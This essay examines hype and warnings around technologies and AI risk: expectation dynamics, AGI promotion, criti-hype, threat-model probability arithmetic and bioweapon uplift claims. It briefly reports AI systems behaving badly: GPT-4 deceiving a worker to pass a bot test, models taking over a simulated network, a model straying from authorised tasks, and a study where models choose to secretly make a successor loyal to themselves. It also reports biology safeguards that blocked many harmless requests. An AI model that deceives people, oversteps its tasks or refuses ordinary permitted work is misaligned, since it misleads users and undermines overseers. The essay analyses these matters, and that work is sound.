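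Van Lente and Rip also noticed that scientists present their field as both promising and in need of support. They have to show both to get public money, because industry would pay for research that was certain to succeed, and nobody should pay for research that was hopeless. The same people therefore have reason to claim that a technology is nearly ready when they describe its benefits and far from ready when they explain what the grant is for. Rip later found a related habit among promoters of nanotechnology, who treated it as revolutionary when they discussed its promise and as nothing very new when they discussed its risks.

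The case is hard to interpret, though, because membranes do work. Funders may have felt bound by the promise, or they may have kept paying because the results were good. The effect of expectations alone is easier to see in a field where the promise exceeded the results.

### Pig hearts and the certainty trough

Brown and Michael studied such a field, xenotransplantation, in which animal organs and tissues are transplanted into people. In the early 1990s researchers learned to give pig tissue some genetic markers of the human immune system, which revived hopes that patients' bodies would accept it. A leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A researcher recalled colleagues talking as if people would "automatically" get a pig heart at fifty. There were further immune barriers beyond hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ, but a government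 regulator remembered the belief that once doctors had overcome it, the rest would be "plain sailing".

By then, expectations about xenotransplantation had already shaped institutions. The regulator explained that the official committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because everyone had expected whole organs rather than treatments such as cells for the brain. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) reports that hopes of future benefit were also used to justify primate experiments among the most severe British law allowed. As evidence of success stayed thin, promoters found the promise harder to maintain. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

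Most of the interviewees described early optimism about xenotransplantation followed by disappointment, but they disagreed about what this meant for stem cells, the next field to raise great hopes. A kidney surgeon called putting a pig kidney into a human being "an unnatural thing to do", but saw no reason to expect the same biological obstacles with stem cells. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to run into the "same brick walls", because people raising money for any new field are under pressure to hype it.

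Brown and Michael argue that both men were using a past expectation to influence a present one. The surgeon's version helps stem-cell research win support, while the researcher's version helps hold it back. People do the same with AI when they cite earlier booms that collapsed or earlier sceptics who were wrong. Such histories are some evidence about how enthusiasts and sceptics tend to err, but they cannot replace evidence about the technology in question. Surgeons have since transplanted genetically modified pig hearts and kidneys into living patients, so the promise of the 1990s was badly wrong about timing but not entirely wrong.

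Brown and Michael used the "certainty trough", a concept from MacKenzie's research on nuclear missile guidance, to explain who believed what. The trough appears on a graph of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the laboratory. Those who do the research are very uncertain, because they have seen experiments fail and know how much depends on small details. Outsiders who oppose the technology, or are committed to a rival one, are uncertain too. Uncertainty is lowest among the users in between, who rely on the results without having watched anyone produce them. In AI, the equivalent of these users might be a minister who has read that a model took over a company network, but not that the network had no defenders.

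The model has problems, some of which Brown and Michael point out. Scientists often make confident claims in public about work they doubt in private. Brown and Michael explain this by treating the scientist as both a researcher and an entrepreneur, and counting the entrepreneur as a user of the researcher's knowledge. That fits the head of an AI company fairly well, but it also makes the model harder to refute, since it can accommodate both doubt and confidence among the people closest to the work. The trough also changes over time, and in xenotransplantation it narrowed as the setbacks became known. The evidence is what Brown and Michael call a "small fieldwork snapshot", drawn from people looking back after things had gone badly. The model also describes people's certainty rather than their accuracy, and an engineer who has seen a system fail a hundred times may underestimate the next version.

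### AGI as an umbrella term

The term "AGI" has had much the same effect as "membrane technology", on a far larger scale. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects statements by promoters of AGI, and most of van Lente and Rip's steps are recognisable in them. The term covers anything from a machine that matches people at intellectual work to one that is conscious, so an improved chatbot can count as progress towards curing diseases or colonising the galaxy. It reached a wide audience in 2018, when OpenAI declared that its mission was to make sure AGI benefits all of humanity. Others then had to take a position on AGI, including people who thought the promise was exaggerated. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, told the US Senate in May 2023 that "we're not that close" to it.

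An agenda and funding followed the promise of AGI. Military analysts began writing about an AGI arms race with China. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up, with AGI research as an explicit aim. OpenAI and Microsoft also reportedly turned the promise into a benchmark between them, defining the achievement of AGI as reaching at least $100 billion in profits.

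Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype", meaning long-term overpromising about a transformation of civilisation that nobody can yet check. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but he argues that deep hype survives because it depends on uncertainties that promoters can keep open. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and what it would be worth. If a forecast fails, its author can move the date or change the definition. Another five uncertainties concern AGI's effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

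The fit with the membrane case is loose in several places. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and based on selected statements, so it can show that promoters talked about AGI and that investors put in money, but not that the talk caused them to invest. ChatGPT was already in use when Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and investors may have been buying a share of that existing product. He himself writes that AGI gains credibility from the "visible progress" of generative AI.

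He also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. He cites researchers who think today's methods cannot achieve it, but also others who think language models already have. His account of the funding can't settle whether AGI is feasible, for the reason the bank example shows. His remark that deep hype often persists "without delivering tangible progress" is hard to reconcile with the cyber results of 2026, which are progress even though they aren't AGI.

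Some of the promises can be checked. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce, and in June that year Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Anyone can compare the first forecast with what companies now do. Checking the second also requires a definition of AGI. It seems a mistake to put promises of a galactic civilisation in the same category as these dated forecasts.

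Finally, promoters of membranes did not warn that the technology might wipe out humanity. Like AI Now, Belsunces Gonçalves thinks such warnings about AGI serve the industry, in his view by making its leaders look responsible. But a warning can also create an obligation to stop. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, which is unlikely to attract investment in them. Belsunces Gonçalves places the letter six days after the Senate hearing, but it came almost two months before, so his chronology is not a reliable guide to who was responding to whom.

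### When the talk becomes training data

Promises and warnings could also affect AI in a way that they could not affect membranes or pig hearts. Developers train language models on text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text describes AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, warnings about misbehaving AI might help cause that misbehaviour. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend.

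Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent non-human minds. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

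The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Of these scenarios, 2,671 were drawn from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 were drawn from textbooks and had no matching documents, to test whether the effect would carry over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training as an assistant.

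| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples have a large effect that carries over to new questions, while bad examples have an effect of only six percentage points on the article questions and none on the others. Each question has two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one half the time. Scores of 45% and 51% could therefore come from models with no strong tendency either way.

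The filtered model chose the misaligned option less often on both sets of questions, which is better evidence that existing writing about AI does harm. But the filter removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI as well as warnings, so the result can't show that the warnings caused the harm.

Tice and colleagues then trained the models further to be helpful assistants, as developers normally do. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that seeing bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm persisted.

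These experiments show that training on text about AI can change which option a small model chooses in a written scenario. Extending this result to frontier models, or to what models do when they can act, is an inference. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs and measure how much the results vary by chance, and their assistant training was simpler than what leading companies use. The experiments also measured what models tend to choose, not what they are able to do, so they are not evidence that writing about a dangerous ability gives a model that ability.

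These findings also give little reason to keep quiet about AI risk. Adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples described the danger in some detail, showing an AI that considers a harmful action and then decides against it.

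## Hype, warnings and the hype cycle

Hype is promotion that claims more for a technology than the evidence supports. People have long used the word for AI companies' promises. Many critics now use it for the companies' warnings too, arguing that a firm that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful.

The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, defines hype as communication that exaggerates the benefits of a science or technology, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Unlike the fraud at Theranos, a company that made up claims about what its blood-testing technology could do, hype doesn't require lying. In 2016, for example, the *Washington Post* accurately reported that a stem-cell experiment had helped a stroke patient walk. The trial was designed to check safety and had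 18 patients and no comparison group. The article mentioned the small numbers and the purpose, and the lead researcher urged caution about overselling. But he also described a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again, and readers were likely to remember her rather than the six patients who had serious adverse effects.

A forecast can also fail without having been hype. *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* observes that when a project disappoints, people start calling the original expectations hype, and that often only the "framing" separates the two. That seems too pessimistic. Whether a claim is hype depends on what the speaker had reason to believe at the time. A forecaster who gives a technology a 30% chance of working by 2030, and explains why, has not hyped it if it fails, but a promoter who calls it a certainty has, even if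 it succeeds.

Exaggerated warnings are harder to classify than exaggerated promises. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts any claim about AI's abilities as hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support, which includes unsupported warnings. Read strictly, her definition also covers forecasts that openly state their assumptions. Intemann uses "hype" only for exaggerated benefits and calls exaggerated dangers "alarmism". She adds that how much evidence a warning needs depends partly on the consequences of being wrong.

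Intemann's example is the biologist Patricia Hunt. In 1998 Hunt found that the eggs of her laboratory mice were deteriorating because someone had washed their plastic cages with the wrong detergent, which released the chemical BPA. She warned the public, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann thinks the warning may have been reasonable, even though the evidence about humans was thin, because manufacturers were putting BPA in baby bottles. But it doesn't follow that high stakes justify overstating the evidence. Someone in Hunt's position can say that a chemical might harm babies and that manufacturers should stop using it until they know more, without saying that it does harm them.

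### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated promises about a technology and recasts them as dangers. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, gives social media, biogenetics and AI as examples. A social media company, for instance, might boast to advertisers that it can change what people want. A critic who believes the boast then warns that the company controls people's minds. If the advertising works badly, the critic has endorsed the company's false claim.

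Criti-hype can also misdirect regulators. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) is about "Impossible AI", meaning products sold for tasks that they cannot do. It criticizes US guidance on hiring software for dealing entirely with bias and not with whether the software could predict who would be good at the job. An employer could follow such guidance carefully and end up with a tool that is unbiased but doesn't work. The paper contrasts "actual agonies" with "wishful worries", problems that people would have only if the technology worked as promised.

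A warning about AI is criti-hype if its author repeats a promoter's claim about what AI can do without checking it. For example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari tells a story in which OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), his version nearly matches the one in GPT-4's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and failures. But the system card left out the human testers' prompts and interventions. Harari repeated a capability claim that omitted this help, which made the model seem more independent than it was.

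The term "criti-hype" does not fit a warning that rests on outside tests, such as one about the simulated company network that OpenAI's models took over in December 2026. It also does not fit every warning about a hypothetical ability. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the term to an open letter on AI and to the newspapers that repeated its dramatic claims uncritically. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked whether people should develop minds that "might eventually" outnumber and replace us. That wording marks the ability as hypothetical, so the letter did not present a company's promise as fact. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* attacks the letter for offering no evidence, and this complaint is still reasonable because the letter used the possibility to support an immediate pause.

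Vinsel also makes a complaint similar to Nordmann's about scarce attention. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticises academics who denounce the harms of technology but choose to study whatever is newly fashionable, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. This is a fair objection to studying products that exist mainly in press releases, but it applies much less to AI systems now in wide use.

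### The hype cycle and its record

The best-known account of what happens to hype comes from the consultancy Gartner, whose analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the "hype cycle" in 1995. It is a graph of expectations over time, with five phases:

1. **Technology trigger:** a breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations:** the press reports some successes, and some companies adopt the technology.
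3. **Trough of disillusionment:** projects fail to deliver and interest falls.
4. **Slope of enlightenment:** the surviving suppliers improve their products, and users learn what these are good for.
5. **Plateau of productivity:** the technology becomes mainstream.

Gartner offers the graph to clients as a guide to how early they should invest. The pattern it shows has some support. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes a study of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of the pattern in all three fuels it examined.

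The hype cycle has a poor record across technologies in general. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for the pattern and found what they call "incongruences". Michael Mullany's 2016 review of Gartner's charts since 2000 concluded that few technologies followed an identifiable cycle, and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important ones early. In 2024, *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten never recovered.

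Together, *The Economist*'s two figures suggest that only about half of technologies fall into the trough, since a fifth is 40% of a half. This estimate is rough, and the share is presumably higher among technologies that first had a peak of excitement.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) combined Gartner's reports from different years. Shi and Herniman cite their paper for the problem that the vertical axis can stand for either expectations or visibility. A technology can be widely covered in the news while investors expect little of it. The main alternative is the S-curve, which tracks how many people have adopted a technology. Adoption is easier to count, but the S-curve can predict little before anyone has adopted the technology, which is when most of the hype cycle happens.

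The pattern also depends on how broad the promise is. Drawing on *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013), Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype is more resilient when a technology has many vague uses, because its promoters can move to another use after a disappointment. This would apply to AI, which has about as broad a range of uses as any technology.

This gives little support to the argument that AI is at the peak of the hype cycle, so disappointment must follow. People can identify a peak reliably only after it has passed. Bushell-Embling (2016) reported in *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* that Gartner put machine learning, the basis of today's AI models, at peak hype in August 2016. Anyone who concluded then that the technology would improve little further was badly wrong.

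The argument also confuses what people expect of AI with what it can do. The tests on simulated company networks showed that AI's abilities kept growing during 2026. Investors might still lose money, because expectations can rise faster than abilities. After internet shares collapsed in 2000, the number of people using the internet kept growing. A sceptic who thinks people expect too much of AI should name a specific expectation and compare it with the evidence, because the graph cannot make that comparison.

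Optimists misuse the curve too. The cryptocurrency critic David Gerard notes that Bitcoin's supporters use it to present each slump as a passing phase before recovery. Even when expectations do rise and fall, the pattern might reveal little about the technology. *Modeling Hype* (2026) reports simulations in which feedback between expectations, media attention and technical progress produces an overshoot. The simulations show how the curve could arise but don't measure how often it does.

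### Are warnings a form of advertising?

In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Quanta Magazine likewise suggests that alarming stories in system cards may be the best advertising a company could have. The argument is that warnings benefit AI firms by making them seem powerful, so listeners should discount the warnings.

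The argument that firms' warnings about AI serve as advertising works much better for warnings about misuse than for warnings about loss of control. It is largely true that firms gain from seeming powerful, especially with investors. A bank might pay well for a model that can find holes in its security, so a warning that criminals could misuse the model advertises something the bank wants. But the bank has no use for a model that ignores its instructions, so a warning that people may lose control of AI describes a defect, at least to customers.

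Evidence that warnings make AI seem powerful is weaker. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments only slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause harm, and the participants were not rating a company or deciding whether to buy anything. The warnings have not caught on widely either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI in research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. Warnings might still impress investors and ministers, but neither study tested this.

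Warnings about AI may have helped start-ups that needed attention, but established firms seem to prefer reassurance. If warnings were good advertising, more of the industry would presumably issue them. Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most large models, grew in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, yet its head, Jensen Huang, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2023, when his company was far more valuable, he said he did not think we would all go extinct.

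Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, gives a different motive, which is to avoid regulation. When cigarette companies faced evidence of harm in 1953, they asked for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophes, so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the companies seem able to manage the danger. He says some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. He notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of extinction that September and later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

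This shows that executives did not act on their warnings, but a company that fears AI might keep building it anyway because its rivals would not stop. The sequence of events in Brussels doesn't show that talk of extinction weakened the Act. The comparison with tobacco is awkward too, since cigarette companies played down danger to protect their interests. Kayser-Bril himself notes that the nuclear industry has always done the same. If AI companies are the exception, they may have found a new strategy, or some of their leaders may believe what they say.

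Warnings also have drawbacks for AI companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that AI executives told the public their products could replace people or worse, and now seem baffled that the public believed them. Companies have also faced more direct setbacks over safety. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible breaches of US consumer protection law. The shelved release is hard to explain as advertising, although a model that strays from its authorised tasks is also a poor product. Neither case shows that warnings themselves lose companies money. Nobody seems to have measured whether warnings help companies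 more than they hurt them.

If firms do profit from warnings, though, their warnings are less reliable, because they are more likely to issue them whether or not they are true. In a hypothetical case, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then hears its developer say that it is.

| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Listener's estimate after the warning |
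|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the developer would issue the warning whether or not the model was dangerous, so the warning is no evidence either way. The listener's estimate therefore returns to 10% rather than falling below it. To treat the warning as evidence of safety, the listener would have to believe that companies warn more often about safe models than about dangerous ones. The same discount applies to reassurances, because executives have a motive to give those too.

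A speaker's financial interest is a reason to discount claims that rest on their word alone, but not tests run by outsiders or warnings from people with nothing to sell. In September 2026, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, many people dismissed a post by the company's safety researcher Evan Hubinger as either a gaffe or marketing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) responded that influential figures had said similar things for years. It cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, as well as Elon Musk and Anthropic's own head, Dario Amodei. Musk and Amodei run AI companies, so citing them does little to answer the charge of self-interest. Hinton is more credible because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely, but his figure is still a personal estimate that needs its own support.

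Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "unsubstantiated claims of power". Because her objection is that evidence is missing, evidence can answer it. The 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos was largely about how much of that evidence outsiders could see.

### Researchers' own part

Hype comes from researchers as well as companies, and Thais places much of the responsibility on the researchers. She says they may describe a high score on a multiple-choice benchmark as "language understanding", or test a system on tidy data and leave others to find out how it performs elsewhere. She cites a "novelty trap", in which researchers exaggerate the speed and originality of their work because funders expect quick results. In one case, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising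 objects in pictures.

Some of her examples are less convincing. She criticizes the researchers behind AlphaZero, a game-playing system, for calling it "superhuman" and saying that it worked "without human knowledge". The second phrase is misleading, because humans designed the system with the rules of the game in mind. But AlphaZero played better than any human, so "superhuman" was accurate.

Medical researchers have counted promotional words in their own field. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* found that words such as "novel", "crucial" and "transformative" became more common between 1985 and 2020 in abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* reports that 133 of the 139 adjectives in that study became more common, with a mean increase of 1,404%. The mean exaggerates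 the change, because a word that was once very rare can rise by thousands of per cent and still be uncommon. In 112,916 orthopaedic abstracts, the average number of such adjectives per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6.

Because these studies count words, they don't show whether a treatment called "novel" was new. Intemann objects to purely empirical counts of hype for this reason. Still, the same vocabulary has spread through funding announcements and grant applications, which suggests competition for money is part of the cause. *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* attributes exaggeration about stem cells to similar pressure.

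AI safety researchers also face pressure to overstate their claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. A researcher who depends on such money has a reason to make a danger sound near, just as a start-up has a reason to make a product sound finished. In both cases, the incentive is a reason to check the evidence, but not to assume it is bad.

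### What false alarms do

An exaggerated warning can cause immediate harm. In 1995 American news services, following a press release from the American Heart Association, reported that a common type of blood-pressure drug might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. Intemann explains that the reports failed to mention that the risk applied mainly to people who already had heart disease, and that the studies concerned short-acting versions of the drugs at higher than normal doses. Some frightened patients stopped taking their medicine.

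The slower harm is that people may ignore the next warning. Weather researchers have been able to measure this because a tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996, found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated. Perhaps people are more willing to excuse a false alarm when a hurricane changes course, because they can follow the storm on television.

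Some false alarms are unavoidable even if everyone is honest. If a forecaster warns of every disaster that has a 20% chance of happening, about four in five of those disasters won't happen, though each warning may have been justified. Listeners can judge the forecaster fairly only if the warnings included the 20% figure. Otherwise, they will count each disaster that doesn't happen as a mistake.

AI warnings differ from tornado warnings in ways that make the comparison uncertain. If developers fix a problem because they were warned about it, the warning will look false afterwards. Many AI warnings also have no date, so no event can prove them wrong, and the people who issue them can't build a track record, good or bad.

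## What unmarked projections do to risk estimates and threat models

Analysts can't estimate the risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe by counting past cases, so they estimate the probability of each step in a threat model and multiply the probabilities. If one step requires an AI ability that researchers expect but nobody has demonstrated, and an analyst treats that ability as established, the overall risk estimate will be too high even if the other estimates are accurate.

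### The arithmetic of a dropped "if"

Suppose criminals hope to rob a bank by computer within two years, using an AI model that does not exist yet.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| A model appears that can get the criminals into a guarded bank's network | 0.6 |
| They reach the payment system | 0.5 |
| They move money before the bank stops them | 0.3 |
| They keep it | 0.2 |

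The four figures multiply to 0.018, so the estimated chance of the robbery is just under 2%. Suppose a writer describes the expected model in the present tense ("AI can break into guarded banks") and an analyst believes it. The first figure becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.03. If the analyst also treats the second step as fact, the product is 0.06, more than three times the original estimate, although nobody has learned anything new about AI or banks.

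The figure of 0.03 is correct only as the probability of the robbery if such a model existed, and an analyst can publish it with that condition stated. Dropping the condition is the mistake Nordmann called foreshortening the conditional. Treating a step as certain divides the total by that step's probability, so it inflates the total most when the step is unlikely. Treating only the fourth step as certain raises the total fivefold, to 0.09.

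The reverse error is to set a step's probability to zero because nobody has demonstrated it. The estimated probability of the robbery is then zero too, whatever anyone learns about the other steps. If the robbery would cost the bank £100 million, the expected loss is £1.8 million by the original estimate and £6 million with the first two steps taken as facts. A £4 million safeguard that would prevent the robbery is worth buying only at the second figure. With a step set to zero, even a £10,000 safeguard looks wasteful.

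Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. In this example the criminals can't reach the payment system without first getting into the network, so their overall chance of reaching it is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. An analyst who enters 0.3 for the second step double-counts the difficulty of getting in, and the total drops to about 0.011. An analyst can also make the total too high by overlooking an assumption that several steps share. If all four estimates were made assuming that AI keeps improving at its present rate, and the chance of that is 0.7, the total should be about 0.013.

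If a test later demonstrates the first step, the estimate should rise to 0.03. It should rise further only if the test also provides evidence about the later steps, for example if the model gets in so quickly that the criminals would have hours to spare. The estimate also covers only one route. The criminals might bribe an employee instead, so a low figure doesn't show that the bank is safe.

### What AI adds

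Even a correct total can overstate the risk that AI adds, because the criminals might have succeeded without it. Suppose the model now exists and gives them a 3% chance of success. If they would have had a 2.5% chance with their existing tools, the model adds half a percentage point. If they would have had a 0.1% chance, it adds 2.9 points and makes them 30 times as likely to succeed. The model is equally capable in both cases, but its uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than with their other tools, is very different. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with people who don't have the model, so a test of the model alone can't do it.

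Marginal risk is the risk that a particular release adds to what is already available, so it depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare a new model with the internet alone or with models that anyone can already use, and the second comparison usually gives a smaller number. Both are legitimate, but small increases can add up to a large one that the second comparison misses. If each of ten successive models makes attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the last, every developer can call its own contribution minor, even though attackers end up about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were before the first model.

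Uplift also depends on which step the AI helps with. If people already manage a step nine times out of ten, perfect help with it can raise their overall chance of success by at most 11%. Help with a step where most people fail could more than double it. This matters for biological weapons, where some of the work is reading and planning and some is skilled manual work.

### A forecast for the Senate

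In July 2023 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee about six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help people misuse biology. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) that the systems of the day could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". His extrapolation to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers put safeguards in place.

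His claim about existing systems was at most an inference, because Anthropic described its findings only in outline and offered senators the details in private. His claim about the future was a projection, and he labelled it as one. He based it on growth in the number of chips used to train a model, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. Multiplied together, his figures give growth of roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, which is anything from 32-fold over two years to 8,000-fold over three. These figures measure what goes into a model, and the testimony has no method for working out how much growth would let a model supply a missing step in making a weapon.

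Most of the press coverage made clear that this was a projection. Fox News reported the danger as a medium-term risk that could be a few years away. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared such weapons "in as little as two years", which drops the later end of the range. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) says in one sentence that he told senators AI "could help" unskilled people develop biological weapons. The article mentions the medium term elsewhere, but readers who see only that sentence quoted won't know whether AI could do this already.

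A more serious complaint about policy papers was that they cited projections as findings. A 2023 paper on open-source AI recommended that developers withhold models whose risks outweigh their benefits, such as those that can materially help people make biological weapons. One critic objected that the supporting citations led to two studies without control groups. Such studies can show what people got from a chatbot but not what they would have found without it, so they are poor evidence that the chatbot helped. The paper did note that it was not claiming existing models were too risky or making any prediction about the next generation, and the critic admitted paying too little attention to the difference between present and future models.

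The critic's remaining point, that the paper made different claims in different places, seems right. In the note, the dangerous model was hypothetical. Elsewhere the paper called it prudent to assume that the next generation might be capable enough to pose extreme risks, and it recommended specific steps for governments to take soon. Governments may well have reason to prepare for an ability before anyone has demonstrated it, but the argument for doing so has to rest on the projection. Citing uncontrolled studies made the projection look better supported than it was.

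In 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and OpenAI each ran a controlled study comparing people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that both studies tested planning and finding information, and nobody had to carry out a plan in a laboratory. The studies did not directly show that AI gave attackers no help even in 2024, and they provide very little evidence about the models of 2026.

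### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

In May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Some were meant to keep the model from helping with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a "precautionary decision". The model had done better than its predecessors on Anthropic's evaluations, and the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would give uplift to people with a basic scientific or technical education. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, those evaluations included uplift trials, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and questions about virology.

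Saying that a model "can" or "cannot" do something is a claim about the model, while saying that a developer "cannot rule out" an ability means only that the evidence has not made the developer confident enough that the ability is absent. Suppose a developer will go without safeguards only if it thinks there is less than a 5% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If testing leaves its estimate at 20%, the developer can't rule the ability out, although it thinks the model probably lacks it. It also can't rule the ability out if testing leaves the estimate at 90%. A reader who takes "cannot rule out" to mean "can" or "cannot" is therefore guessing. In a threat model, the step that depends on the ability should get a probability between 0 and 1, preferably with a range.

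The phrase "can't rule out" can also reflect poor testing, since someone who has never tested a model can't rule out anything about it. The phrase was news in May 2025 because Anthropic had been confident about its earlier models and said it had lost that confidence because of better results.

Precautionary treatment means acting as if a system had a dangerous ability because tests could not rule it out. This can be sensible when the probability that it has the ability is 20%, since a small chance of a catastrophe may easily justify a filter. But the filter is not further evidence that the model is dangerous. Anyone who argues that Claude must be able to help make biological weapons because Anthropic took precautions against it is treating a doubtful inference as a demonstrated ability. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, avoided this mistake in a press interview that Longterm Wiki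 reposted. He said the company's modelling suggested that making something like COVID or a more dangerous flu "might be possible" with the model's help.

Precautions can block harmless use. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The safeguards also had a gap. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months from May 2025. Most of those contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, but the gap means that Anthropic overstated its safeguards when it announced them.

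### The laboratory trial

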